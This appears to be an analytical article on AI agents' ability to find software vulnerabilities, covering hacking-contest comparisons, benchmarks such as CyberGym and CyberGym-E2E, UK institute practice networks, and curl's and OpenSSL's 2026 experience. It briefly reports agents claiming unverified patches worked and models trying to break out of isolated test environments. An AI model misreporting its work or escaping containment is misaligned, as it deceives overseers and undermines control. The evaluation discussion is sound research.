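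An experienced person could still help a strong agent. The researchers asked the private agent's developers to work with it on the five puzzles it had failed. Together they solved two, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have won the competition. In one of them, the agent had wasted its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine without a display. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the program. The test was generous because the developers, unlike the human teams, got a second chance at puzzles they already knew were hard for the agent.

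Results also depended on the kind of puzzle. On one cryptography puzzle, 75% of the agent set-ups succeeded, compared with 51% of the human teams. In reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program behaves without its source code, people's success rate was about ten percentage points higher. However, the agents' average includes the weak models, and the two best set-ups solved two of the three puzzles.

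The study shows that an agent could beat most teams of students, many of whom were using AI themselves, but it provides much less evidence about how agents compare with experts. A competition puzzle also has a known solution, while a researcher examining real software may spend weeks on code that turns out to be sound.

### Xbow on the HackerOne leaderboard

The startup Xbow tested its agent against people on real systems through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their products and often pay for the flaws they find. In June 2025 Xbow announced that its agent had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. By August the agent had also led the global ranking for the second quarter. In *XBOW on HackerOne*, Waisman (2025), the company's head of security, wrote that this proved an AI could "perform at the highest level of security research".

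HackerOne's ranking depends too much on the number of reports to prove that models do better than human experts. HackerOne gives a researcher seven reputation points for a report that a company accepts and none for one that it considers merely informative. It deducts five points for a report that does not apply, unless the researcher withdraws it. A bounty can add up to 50 points, depending on its relative size, according to HackerOne's *Signal and Impact*. About eight accepted reports without a bounty therefore earn as many points as one with the largest bounty.

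XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* breaks down most of the agent's nearly 1,060 reports:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted, but not fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

The post also says the companies confirmed every submission, which does not fit these numbers. Lbath and colleagues count 72% of the 886 closed reports as genuine, but that includes duplicates. Without them, the share is 49%. Some of the informative reports may have described real flaws that a company's rules excluded. Over 90 days, the companies rated 296 of the reports as critical or high severity and 589 as medium or low.

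Xbow ranks lower when judged by earnings. *Milestone announcements by young AI applications startups*, a post on LessWrong, calculated that Xbow had earned less than $40,000 in bounties since February 2024, well below what professional bounty hunters make. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, Xbow's founder, Oege de Moor, acknowledged that the agent cost more to run than it had earned.

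It also had help from Xbow's staff, who built a system for choosing promising targets and curated some of the companies' rules by hand. They reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. The leaderboard therefore ranked a company's specialists and computers against individual researchers, many of whom worked alone. HackerOne later separated the two groups.

Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that such tools excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. He thought they would struggle to find flaws that require an understanding of what an application is supposed to do, such as a loophole in a company's workflow. De Moor disputed the suggestion that Xbow found only simple flaws. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* reports that individual researchers still found most high-impact flaws worldwide, though HackerOne's business depends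 on those researchers.

Still, Xbow's agent found hundreds of real flaws in live commercial systems without seeing their source code. One was a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product that affected more than 2,000 machines. Few people could have examined so many targets in the same time. This is good evidence that an agent could produce more accepted reports than an individual, but only weak evidence that it could find subtler flaws.

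### Comparisons since July 2026

All of these tests used models that companies have since replaced, and newer comparisons are mixed. In July 2026, an AI entrant reached the final of Codegate, a large international hacking competition in Seoul. It finished 18th in the general division, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026), an article from the South Korean outlet Newsway. In August, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that in contests run by the training company Hack The Box, teams that used AI solved challenges faster, but the top human team solved more of them.

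As in the earlier results, AI helped most with speed, and the best people still solved more. But the contests used puzzles, and the results depend heavily on who else enters. Finishing 18th among finalists at a major event could require more skill than coming second in a university contest.

The evidence from real software is rather different. Lbath and colleagues compared 2026 CVE records that credit an AI system with other records from the same issuing organisations. About the same share of each group had a critical or high severity rating, so the AI systems do not seem to have found mostly trivial flaws. The records don't show how much time or money anyone spent, so the comparison doesn't account for differences in effort. Many of the other discoveries may have involved AI that nobody mentioned.

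Agents still sometimes need human expertise. For example, an expert had to get the Arizona State University agent past one of Linux's defences. In a November interview, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that human hackers still did better in some areas (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*).

The models have kept improving, however. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network. The summer's contests are therefore a poor guide to what the newest models can do. But this result doesn't show how an expert would have done on the same network, or whether the same model would find more flaws in unfamiliar source code than an expert would.

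### Designing a fair contest

A fair contest would need code that neither side has studied and people who are experts in the target software. These requirements seem to conflict, but unreleased versions of several established programs could satisfy both. Experienced developers and security researchers would know how each program works without having seen the new code, and the models could not have read about its flaws in training. Neither side should have internet access, since either might find a discussion of a similar flaw.

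The organisers could plant some flaws and leave the rest of the code as it was. They could then count how many planted flaws each side missed, which isn't possible in an ordinary search. Including natural flaws would guard against rewarding skill at spotting artificial ones. DARPA's final had both kinds, but no human competitors.

It is hard to give agents and experts equal time because an agent can run a thousand copies of itself at once. A one-hour deadline therefore favours the agent, but limiting all its copies to a combined hour of computing time probably favours the person. The organisers could run one contest with the same deadline for everyone and another with the same budget, counting both wages and model use. Each should last at least a week or two, like a normal penetration test. Experts should work with their usual tools, and a separate group of experts should also have AI, because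 a person working with an agent may do better than either alone.

Independent reviewers should check the findings without knowing who sent them, and reproduce each flaw before counting it. They should agree on the scoring beforehand and publish separate figures for real flaws, their severity, false reports and cost. Otherwise the winner could depend on the scoring formula, as second place may have in the ARTEMIS study.

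The contest would also need many more people. In the ARTEMIS study, the professionals made between 3 and 13 valid findings each, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. If results varied as much on both sides of the contest, the organisers would need roughly 50 people and 50 separate agent runs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of two findings. At $60 an hour, two weeks of work by 50 people would cost about $240,000, and the specialists the contest most needs would probably charge more.

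## What the benchmarks measure

Contests against human experts are slow and expensive, so AI developers usually track progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. Several developers use CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, to measure their models' security skills. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built CyberGym from 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. They took the flaws from OSS-Fuzz's records, so for each one they had the faulty code, the repaired code and an input that crashed only the faulty version. The median task involves 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code.

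In the main task, an agent receives the faulty code and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The agent can try inputs on the program, read the error messages and revise. An input succeeds if it crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one, with sanitizers on in both. Checking the repaired version excludes crashes caused by other flaws. In the photo library, a file with a false caption length would succeed because the repaired library would reject it. A file that crashed both versions through a bad image size would fail, even though it revealed a real flaw.

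### Four levels of help

Wang and colleagues can make the task easier or harder by changing what the agent receives:

| Level | What the agent receives | In the photo library |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty code | The library's code and nothing else |
| 1 | Also a description of the flaw | "The caption routine doesn't check the caption's length" |
| 2 | Also a record of the crash | The functions that were running, with file names and line numbers |
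| 3 | Also the repair and the repaired code | The new line that compares the two lengths |

Level 0 is the only level at which an agent must discover a flaw without a hint. Level 1 is the main task, and the benchmark's public leaderboard ranks only level 1 results. At level 3, the agent is in the position of an attacker who studies a published patch before users have installed it.

The hints help a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, running in a harness called OpenHands, reproduced about 9.4% of the flaws at level 1 but only 3.5% at level 0. Level 0 is a harsh test, though, because the agent has to find one particular flaw in a program that may contain many.

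### From 18% to 84%

The best result on the full benchmark in the original paper was 17.9%, by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 reached 22.0% with extended reasoning, but only on a random sample of 300 tasks. Developers have since published much higher level 1 scores:

| Published | Model | Score | Flaws reproduced (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | 270 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 1,010 |
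| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 1,252 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 1,233 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 1,263 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | 1,290 |

The Claude scores from 2026 come from Anthropic's system cards, which report each new model's abilities and risks, and the GPT scores come from OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Changes in the test set-up may explain part of the rise. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 without extended reasoning and stopped it after 100 steps, and later testers may not have kept those limits. Reported scores for the same model also differ, as with Opus 4.6, for which the research organisation Epoch AI uses 74%, seven points above Anthropic's April figure. But that difference is small compared with the rise from 270 flaws to 1,263.

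Systems that combine several models score higher still. The security company TrendAI reports in *Ranked First on CyberGym* that its own system led the leaderboard in August 2026 with 97%, ahead of systems from Sangfor (93.2%) and Microsoft (91.0%). The same list has GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5% and Mythos 5 at 83.8%. Anthropic's system card confirms the Mythos 5 score, but the GPT-5.6 Sol score comes only from TrendAI's list.

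Like Fort, TrendAI argues that the system matters more than the model, and it cites its own result as evidence. Its main model was Opus 4.6, so the system seems to have added at least 20 points. But TrendAI reached 97% over 60 rounds of development, whereas Anthropic reports one attempt at each task. TrendAI also drew on more than 15,500 inputs that had triggered earlier flaws in over 180 projects, nearly as many projects as the benchmark contains. Its system solved about 30% of the tasks without calling a language model, by fuzzing and by altering those old inputs. These methods are sensible for testing familiar software, but the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform on software that is new to it.

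Models should not be expected to score 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, attributes some other failures to mismatches between the description, the fix and the reference answer. The company thinks the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real skill.

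Mythos 5 probably came closer to the maximum than its score suggests. Anthropic reports that the model crashed the program in 99.4% of the tasks, so in about 235 tasks its crash did not count. Epoch AI suspects that the instructions don't make it clear enough that only crashes caused by the described flaw earn credit. In September 2026 Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 because the benchmark was saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate good models from better ones.

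### Reproducing a flaw and discovering one

A level 1 score of 84% means that a model reproduced 84% of the known flaws it was tested on, after being told roughly where each one was. It does not mean that the model would find 84% of the flaws in a program, because reproducing a known flaw is closer to confirming a finding than to searching for one. The task is still difficult, since the model must trace a path through a large program and build a file that reaches the flaw. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports.

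The choice of flaws also limits what the score can show. CyberGym covers memory errors, nearly all in C and C++ programs, because a sanitizer can confirm them automatically. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that attribute more than 70% of serious vulnerabilities to memory errors. Those reports are several years old, though, and a model could score 100% without finding a logic flaw. All the flaws also came from OSS-Fuzz, so a fuzzer had already found them, whereas AI systems are best known for finding flaws that fuzzers missed, such as the one in FFmpeg.

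Wang and colleagues did test discovery separately. In total, their agents found 34 zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, nine of them by accident during the main evaluation. In that evaluation, agents wrote 759 inputs that crashed a repaired program, and 35 of those also crashed the newest version. Removing duplicates left the nine zero-days, which had been in the programs for an average of at least 969 days. Another 18 cases were repairs that had not fully fixed the original flaw.

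The other 25 zero-days came from a deliberate search at level 0. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects, with 1,748 programs to test. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to seven zero-days, and GPT-5 caused 56, which led to 22. Both models found four of the same flaws. By the time of the paper, developers had fixed ten of the 34 flaws, and four had CVEs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a reliable guide to real-world ability because GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on both the benchmark and the search for zero-days. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the rankings of two models could match by chance. GPT-5 found only about one zero-day for every 80 programs, and neither result shows whether, for models that score above 80%, benchmark scores still track the ability to find zero-days.

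Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz test comes closer to measuring discovery, because the model gets no hints about the flaws. The version in the company's June and September system cards uses about 830 entry points, from 228 projects, that each have a known crashing input, so success is much more likely than on a random sample. Opus 4.8 caused a crash at 61.5% of them, Mythos Preview at 76.7% and Mythos 5 at 80.0%. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, scored 79.4% and 78.7%.

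Discovery seems to have levelled off on this test, while exploitation kept improving. Mythos 5.1 took full control of 17 programs, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Discovery may have levelled off because the remaining entry points have no flaw that a model could reasonably find, in which case this test is nearly saturated too. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not published the tasks.

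### Finding, proving and repairing in one task

The Berkeley group has since built *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark that starts with discovery. It uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects and gives the agent only the code and the tools to build it. The agent has to find a flaw, write an input that crashes the program, and repair the code so that the crash stops and the developers' tests still pass. It has 90 minutes and $10 of model use per task.

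The researchers then run one more check, which does not affect success. They try the original crashing input on the agent's repaired program to see whether the agent fixed the flaw they had in mind or a different one. They also ran an easier version in which the agent receives the crash and only has to repair it:

| Model | Repair only | Found, proved and repaired any flaw | Did so for the intended flaw |
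|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.4's last two scores differ by about 400 tasks, in which it repaired a flaw other than the intended one. These are real successes, but old versions of programs contain flaws that people have since removed, so finding one of them is easier than finding a flaw in current code. The score for the intended flaw is stricter, and it is far above GPT-4.1's 3.5% at level 0 of the original benchmark, even though the agents here also had to write a repair. The tasks and harnesses differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

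Scores depend on the budget and the harness. Opus 4.6's tokens cost more than those of the other models, and removing the $10 limit raised its success rate from 37.9% to 62.6%. In an earlier round with 615 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 10.6% of the time in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands. OpenHands used up its budget by reading whole files, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines.

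Shi and colleagues state that agents receive no description of the flaw, but in their example of a typical successful run, the agent starts by picking keywords out of a description. If agents did have descriptions, the benchmark would measure reproduction again. The agents probably did not have them, since Opus 4.6 reproduces 67% of described flaws in CyberGym but fixed the intended flaw here in only 15.7% of tasks.

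Shi and colleagues call discovery the main bottleneck because agents repaired more than four-fifths of the flaws when they were given the crash. This doesn't necessarily contradict the view that repair is now the harder part, because a computer marks these patches immediately, while in a real project a volunteer has to read, test and release them. The marking is also lenient. The researchers saw a small share of patches pass even though they added a check at the point of the crash and left the underlying mistake in place. 1Password's stricter standard would have rejected them. In some failed runs, agents also claimed that a patch worked without having checked it.

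### Whether models remember the answers

All the flaws in both benchmarks, and their fixes, were public before the researchers used them, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. Irregular notes that this happened with Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and that some older models' scores had to be lowered as a result.

Both Berkeley teams checked whether models relied on memory by comparing the models' results on flaws made public before and after their training data ended. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the newer flaws.

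| Model | Benchmark | Older flaws | Newer flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CyberGym | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | CyberGym | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | CyberGym | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | CyberGym | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no spending limit | CyberGym-E2E | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | CyberGym-E2E | 21.7% | 13.0% |

Four of the six models did slightly better on the newer flaws. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 each did about 40% worse, but neither drop was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 solved eight of 142 newer flaws, compared with the roughly 14 expected from its success rate on older ones. The test is too small to rule out a moderate effect of memorization, but it makes it unlikely that these models were mostly reproducing memorized answers. GPT-4.1 also found five of the newer flaws, which it could not have seen in training, at level 0, where it was given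 no description.

None of this rules out the possibility that the models now scoring above 80% on CyberGym were trained on information about the software flaws it tests. The newest of those flaws dates from April 2025, and these models' training data presumably runs later than that, so we can't compare their scores on flaws from before and after their training cutoffs. Their training data may also include discussions of the benchmark itself.

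Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a set of challenges that the company wrote and has never published. On the hard ones, which involve chaining several flaws or working out an undocumented protocol, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Scores on Cybench, a public benchmark, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% by November 2025. Since scores rose steeply on both, memorization can't explain most of the progress, although Irregular also changed its harnesses during this period and works closely with the companies whose models it tests.

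### The UK institute's practice networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates new models, runs broader tests. Besides puzzles at four levels of difficulty, it has built practice networks in which an agent must break into one machine after another to reach a set goal. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. It has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, according to MindStudio, a software company.

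Anthropic's June 2026 system card includes the institute's findings on early versions of Mythos 5. The model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview. It never completed Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system, though Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute drew no strong conclusion from that failure, and with so few attempts the difference could be luck. No model had completed a third network, Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but has antivirus software on every machine and other basic defences. The best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

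The institute concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold inside. It cautioned that the test networks are small, nobody responds to the alarms, and the agent receives its starting point and goal. However, a larger budget would probably have raised the scores.

These results are relevant to Wired's claim about autonomy, because the agents carried out long plans without human direction. They are much weaker evidence that agents can find new flaws. The institute fills its networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an agent can succeed without discovering anything unknown to security researchers. The networks are also quickly becoming less useful as tests, as the GPT-6 models' success on the hardest one shows.

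### Why testers wanted new tests

By July 2026 many testers thought the models had outgrown the tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* gives two main reasons. Models had reached the top scores on the public benchmarks, and most of those benchmarks were made up of isolated tasks, such as a staged puzzle or an already fixed flaw. Such tasks don't show how a model would behave in a large, untidy system with people defending it.

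David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public security benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. By the end of 2025 Armadin considered these benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". That was too strong a claim about models in general, since Opus 4.6 still failed about a third of CyberGym's tasks in April 2026. Armadin also sells continuous AI testing, so it gains if customers distrust public scores. But events soon bore out Slater's claim. He wanted tests of longer attacks in realistic surroundings that also measured effort and cost. He warned that such tests were getting harder to run because models were trying to break out of their isolated test environments.

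Many of the replacements measure exploitation. In ExploitGym, for example, an agent receives a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. GPT-5.5-Cyber managed this in 39.5% of cases in June, so the test could still measure large improvements. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It could not make the same calculation for discovery because the best models had already saturated every test it knew of for finding flaws in source code.

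CyberGym-E2E partly fills that gap, and CyberBench, which tests whether models can find and patch flaws, may too. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) ranked a model called Wonder first on 5 November with 80.36%, less than six points ahead of the model in ninth place. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.36% at 5 cents per test, while Wonder cost $3.66. Either cheap models have become nearly as good as expensive ones at this task, or the test no longer measures the difference between them.

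depthfirst would also like benchmarks to count false reports for each confirmed flaw. CyberGym can't do this at level 1, because every task contains a flaw and an agent loses nothing by trying input after input until one works. Someone searching real software also has to recognise when the code is sound, which several of the small models in Fort's experiment could not do.

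## Whether models succeed against hardened programs

Benchmarks reuse known flaws, but Wired's claim was about hardened programs. The best-documented case is curl, the data-transfer tool. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes publicly about nearly all of its security work, including the reports his team rejects. He and his colleagues decide which reports are real, not the companies that sell the models.

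Stenberg's May 2026 posts, collected under *curl up 2026 summary*, report that curl has about 176,000 lines of C. Its developers have written and rewritten the average line about four times. Stenberg estimates that it has 20 to 30 billion installations. Google's OSS-Fuzz has fuzzed it for years, and in November 2024 the project's own automated tests kept more than nine machines busy around the clock, according to Stenberg (2025). Even so, half of the 161 vulnerabilities that curl had published by the end of 2024 had been in the code for more than seven years.

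### From junk reports to real ones

The curl project started paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. In the early years, more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities.

Language models spoiled this arrangement before they were good at finding flaws. In December 2023 someone sent curl a report of a memory error. It was neat, written in good English, and proposed a fix, so Stenberg took much longer to dismiss it than he would have taken with a sloppy report. He read the code three times, couldn't find the error, and asked the sender where it was. He got a series of invented answers and closed the report that afternoon.

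By 2025 the share of curl's reports that described real vulnerabilities had dropped below 5%. Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each. At the low end of those ranges, the year's 185 reports would have taken nearly 280 hours of work. He added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, a Linux news site, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough, and curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. The project also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, but the team disliked GitHub's tools and moved it back on 1 March, without the rewards.

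The reports then improved. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by 22 April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities. More of the rest described ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use.

The rise in the number and quality of curl's bug reports is more likely due to better tools than to the end of its bounty. When someone asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The project had in fact just stopped paying bounties, which had attracted many of the bad reports, but that can't easily explain why reports doubled, or why a higher share of them were real than in the good years of the programme. Developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, also told him in an informal poll that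 they had seen the same change, and presumably not all of those projects had just ended a bounty.

Stenberg predicted close to 50 curl CVEs for the year. The record was 24, set in 2016, which Stenberg attributes partly to a security audit (*more views on curl vulnerabilities*, 2025).

### The Mythos scan

Anthropic offered some open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed a contract and waited for weeks but never got access. He then accepted an offer from someone who already had access to scan curl for him.

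The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability, with low severity. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs not classified as vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought these were well explained and found almost no false positives.

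Five days later, he concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, flaws than earlier tools. AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to two to three hundred bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably to a dozen or more CVEs. Many people quoted the line about marketing, but he also wrote that AI tools are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that he could judge the model only on curl.

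The result is fair evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models, but much weaker evidence about what it could find in curl with more effort. Stenberg reproduces the scan's description of its method, in which several copies of the model read files in parallel and the main session checked each suspected flaw against the source code. The description doesn't mention running curl or fuzzing it. When Anthropic's researchers found the old OpenBSD flaw, they ran the model about a thousand times, and it could test its guesses on a working system.

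Some readers took the single result as a compliment to curl. In a post of 26 May called "The pressure", Stenberg agreed that decades of careful work had made the program unusually solid, but wrote that it still had security problems. Reports were arriving more than once a day, four to five times as often as in 2024. He was spending almost all his time on them, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, already a record.

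By 12 June the number was eighteen, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits had also just spent a week on curl, apparently with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. By then the team had confirmed one as a vulnerability. Finding only one confirmed flaw in a search was therefore not unique to Mythos Preview.

The release in late June fixed all eighteen. AISLE (2026) says it found six and the next AI company three, while researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. AISLE has an obvious interest in that comparison, and people who find vulnerabilities often don't say which model they used. AISLE also thinks Stenberg's post about Mythos set off the wave of searching.

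### The summer pause and the October release

The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced that even e-mails would have to wait until 3 August. One person sent him a report anyway, and he ignored it. The maintainers took holidays and went back to features they had neglected. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, later called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

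Stenberg had expected a flood of reports when it ended. The first came within 30 minutes, but only seven arrived that week, and the team confirmed just one, which was of low severity (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*). On 24 August only three vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. As AISLE documents, Stenberg wrote that day that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. It looked as though the models might be running out of flaws to find.

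By the next day Stenberg had counted 29 reports from AISLE, and six of the company's findings that week became CVEs. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a curl vulnerability found with the company's OSS Scanner, which curl had not yet joined. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high, the second most serious of curl's four severity levels. Stenberg (2026) notes that curl had published only two others at that level since 2021, the latest in October 2023.

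The flaw was a use-after-free in the code for HTTP/2, a common version of the protocol that carries web traffic. In the worst case, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer that connected to it, but this would require so many conditions that Stenberg considers a crash far more likely. The team shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six and released the new version on 14 October, which fixed this flaw and 21 less serious ones.

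This discovery limits what can be concluded from the May scan, which reported no memory errors and listed HTTP/2 among the areas it had covered. Unless somebody introduced the mistake after May, Mythos Preview read the faulty code and missed it. Anthropic hasn't said which model OSS Scanner uses, and Stenberg doesn't describe how much of the work Tong did, so the discovery can only be credited to the researcher and the scanner together.

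AISLE probably found most of the other flaws in the October release. In the posts around *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg credits the company with 35 curl CVEs, more than any other group or individual. He also links to an AISLE article whose title claims 24 from a single audit, 18 of them published that day, and only the October release could plausibly have included that many. Stenberg says skilled people at AISLE back up its tools. He has some ties to the company, since curl uses its product and AISLE quotes his praise in a customer story, but anyone can look up the CVEs.

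### Forty-five findings in one e-mail

By late October the maintainers felt close to their limit. From the 26th they asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where outsiders could help assess and fix them. They also became stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Models were combining curl's many options in sequences that no real application would use, and reporting whatever went wrong. The maintainers can't dismiss every low-severity flaw, because the CVE system has an appeals process through which another organisation could issue a CVE number.

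At about the same time, the maintainer Max Dymond signed curl up for OSS Scanner. On 5 November an automated e-mail announced 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The team worked through the claimed vulnerabilities over the following days and reached these initial verdicts:

| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 | 11% |
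| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong one had the problem backwards. If the maintainers had followed its advice, they would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified far too many problems as vulnerabilities. That seems right. The scanner had identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, an excellent result for most bug-finding tools. Over the rest of the year, about 43% of the reports curl received described ordinary bugs, roughly half the scanner's share. The 11% may also slightly understate the scanner's performance, because some findings might have counted as vulnerabilities before curl raised its standard.

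This looks less efficient when the time people spent handling the findings is counted. The scanner supplied test cases for its findings and patches for many of them. A few of the patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often someone had to study an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. Most were problems no user had ever run into, and he suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

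### One result and a record year

By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Stenberg (2025), in *A curl 2025 review*, gives nine for the previous year.

| Year | curl vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the earlier record) | 24 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 9 |
| 2026, to November | 81 |

The figures for earlier years count published CVEs, while the 81 includes some that were still waiting for a release. The difference is small, because curl has already published at least 69 this year. Its public table numbers vulnerabilities in order and now goes up to 239.

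A scan may find only some of a program's flaws. Mythos Preview found one when it read curl's code in early May. Most of the eighteen vulnerabilities that curl fixed in June were presumably already there, and the scan found at most one of them. AISLE found the most that month, a third of the eighteen. When dozens of people are searching, the total can break records even if each finds very little.

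Repeating a search helps too, because the same model with the same tools often finds different flaws on a second run. Researchers also learn from each other's discoveries. Stenberg describes an "army" of them who wait for curl to publish its repairs, then have their models look for similar mistakes or anything the repairs missed.

The tools probably improved between May and November as well, but curl's record can't show by how much. OSS Scanner found a serious flaw three weeks after Mythos had found none. The difference could be due to a newer model, a better harness, more computing time, Tong's skill or luck.

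New code probably explains less. Developers made 525 changes to curl in the ten weeks before the September release, and any of them could have added a flaw. But flaws in curl had typically gone unnoticed for six or seven years, and AISLE's discoveries in June included the oldest security problem anyone had reported in the project. Unless that pattern changed abruptly in 2026, most of the flaws found that year were old.

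Almost all of these vulnerabilities were of low or medium severity, so the total doesn't mean that curl suddenly became dangerous. AISLE itself says that the flaws left in curl tend to depend on unusual configurations and subtle interactions. Decades of review and hardening seem to have worked much better at removing serious flaws than at removing all flaws.

Curl's figures also help answer whether models find only the memory errors that a sanitizer can confirm, which Anthropic's results left open. Stenberg attributes 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities (17%) to mistakes that a language with automatic memory protection would probably have prevented, compared with about 40% historically. So the great majority of this year's flaws were logic errors of some kind, and the maintainers confirmed them by hand. Years of fuzzing had no doubt removed many of the memory errors, but no comparable effort had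 targeted the rest.

curl is poor evidence of autonomy, however. Stenberg writes that every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI to some extent. He doesn't know, and mostly doesn't care, whether a model did all the work or a specialist used it to check a hunch.

### OpenSSL's twelve vulnerabilities

OpenSSL is at least as hardened as curl. AISLE began running its analyser on the library in August 2025 and found all twelve vulnerabilities fixed in the OpenSSL release of 27 January 2026. Of the discoveries, these probably fit Wired's summary best.

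OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* rates one of the twelve as high, one as moderate and ten as low. It also names the versions that each flaw affects, which gives a minimum age:

| Oldest version listed as affected | Flaws | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.2 (2015) | 3 | Low |
| 1.1.1 (2018) | 4 | Low |
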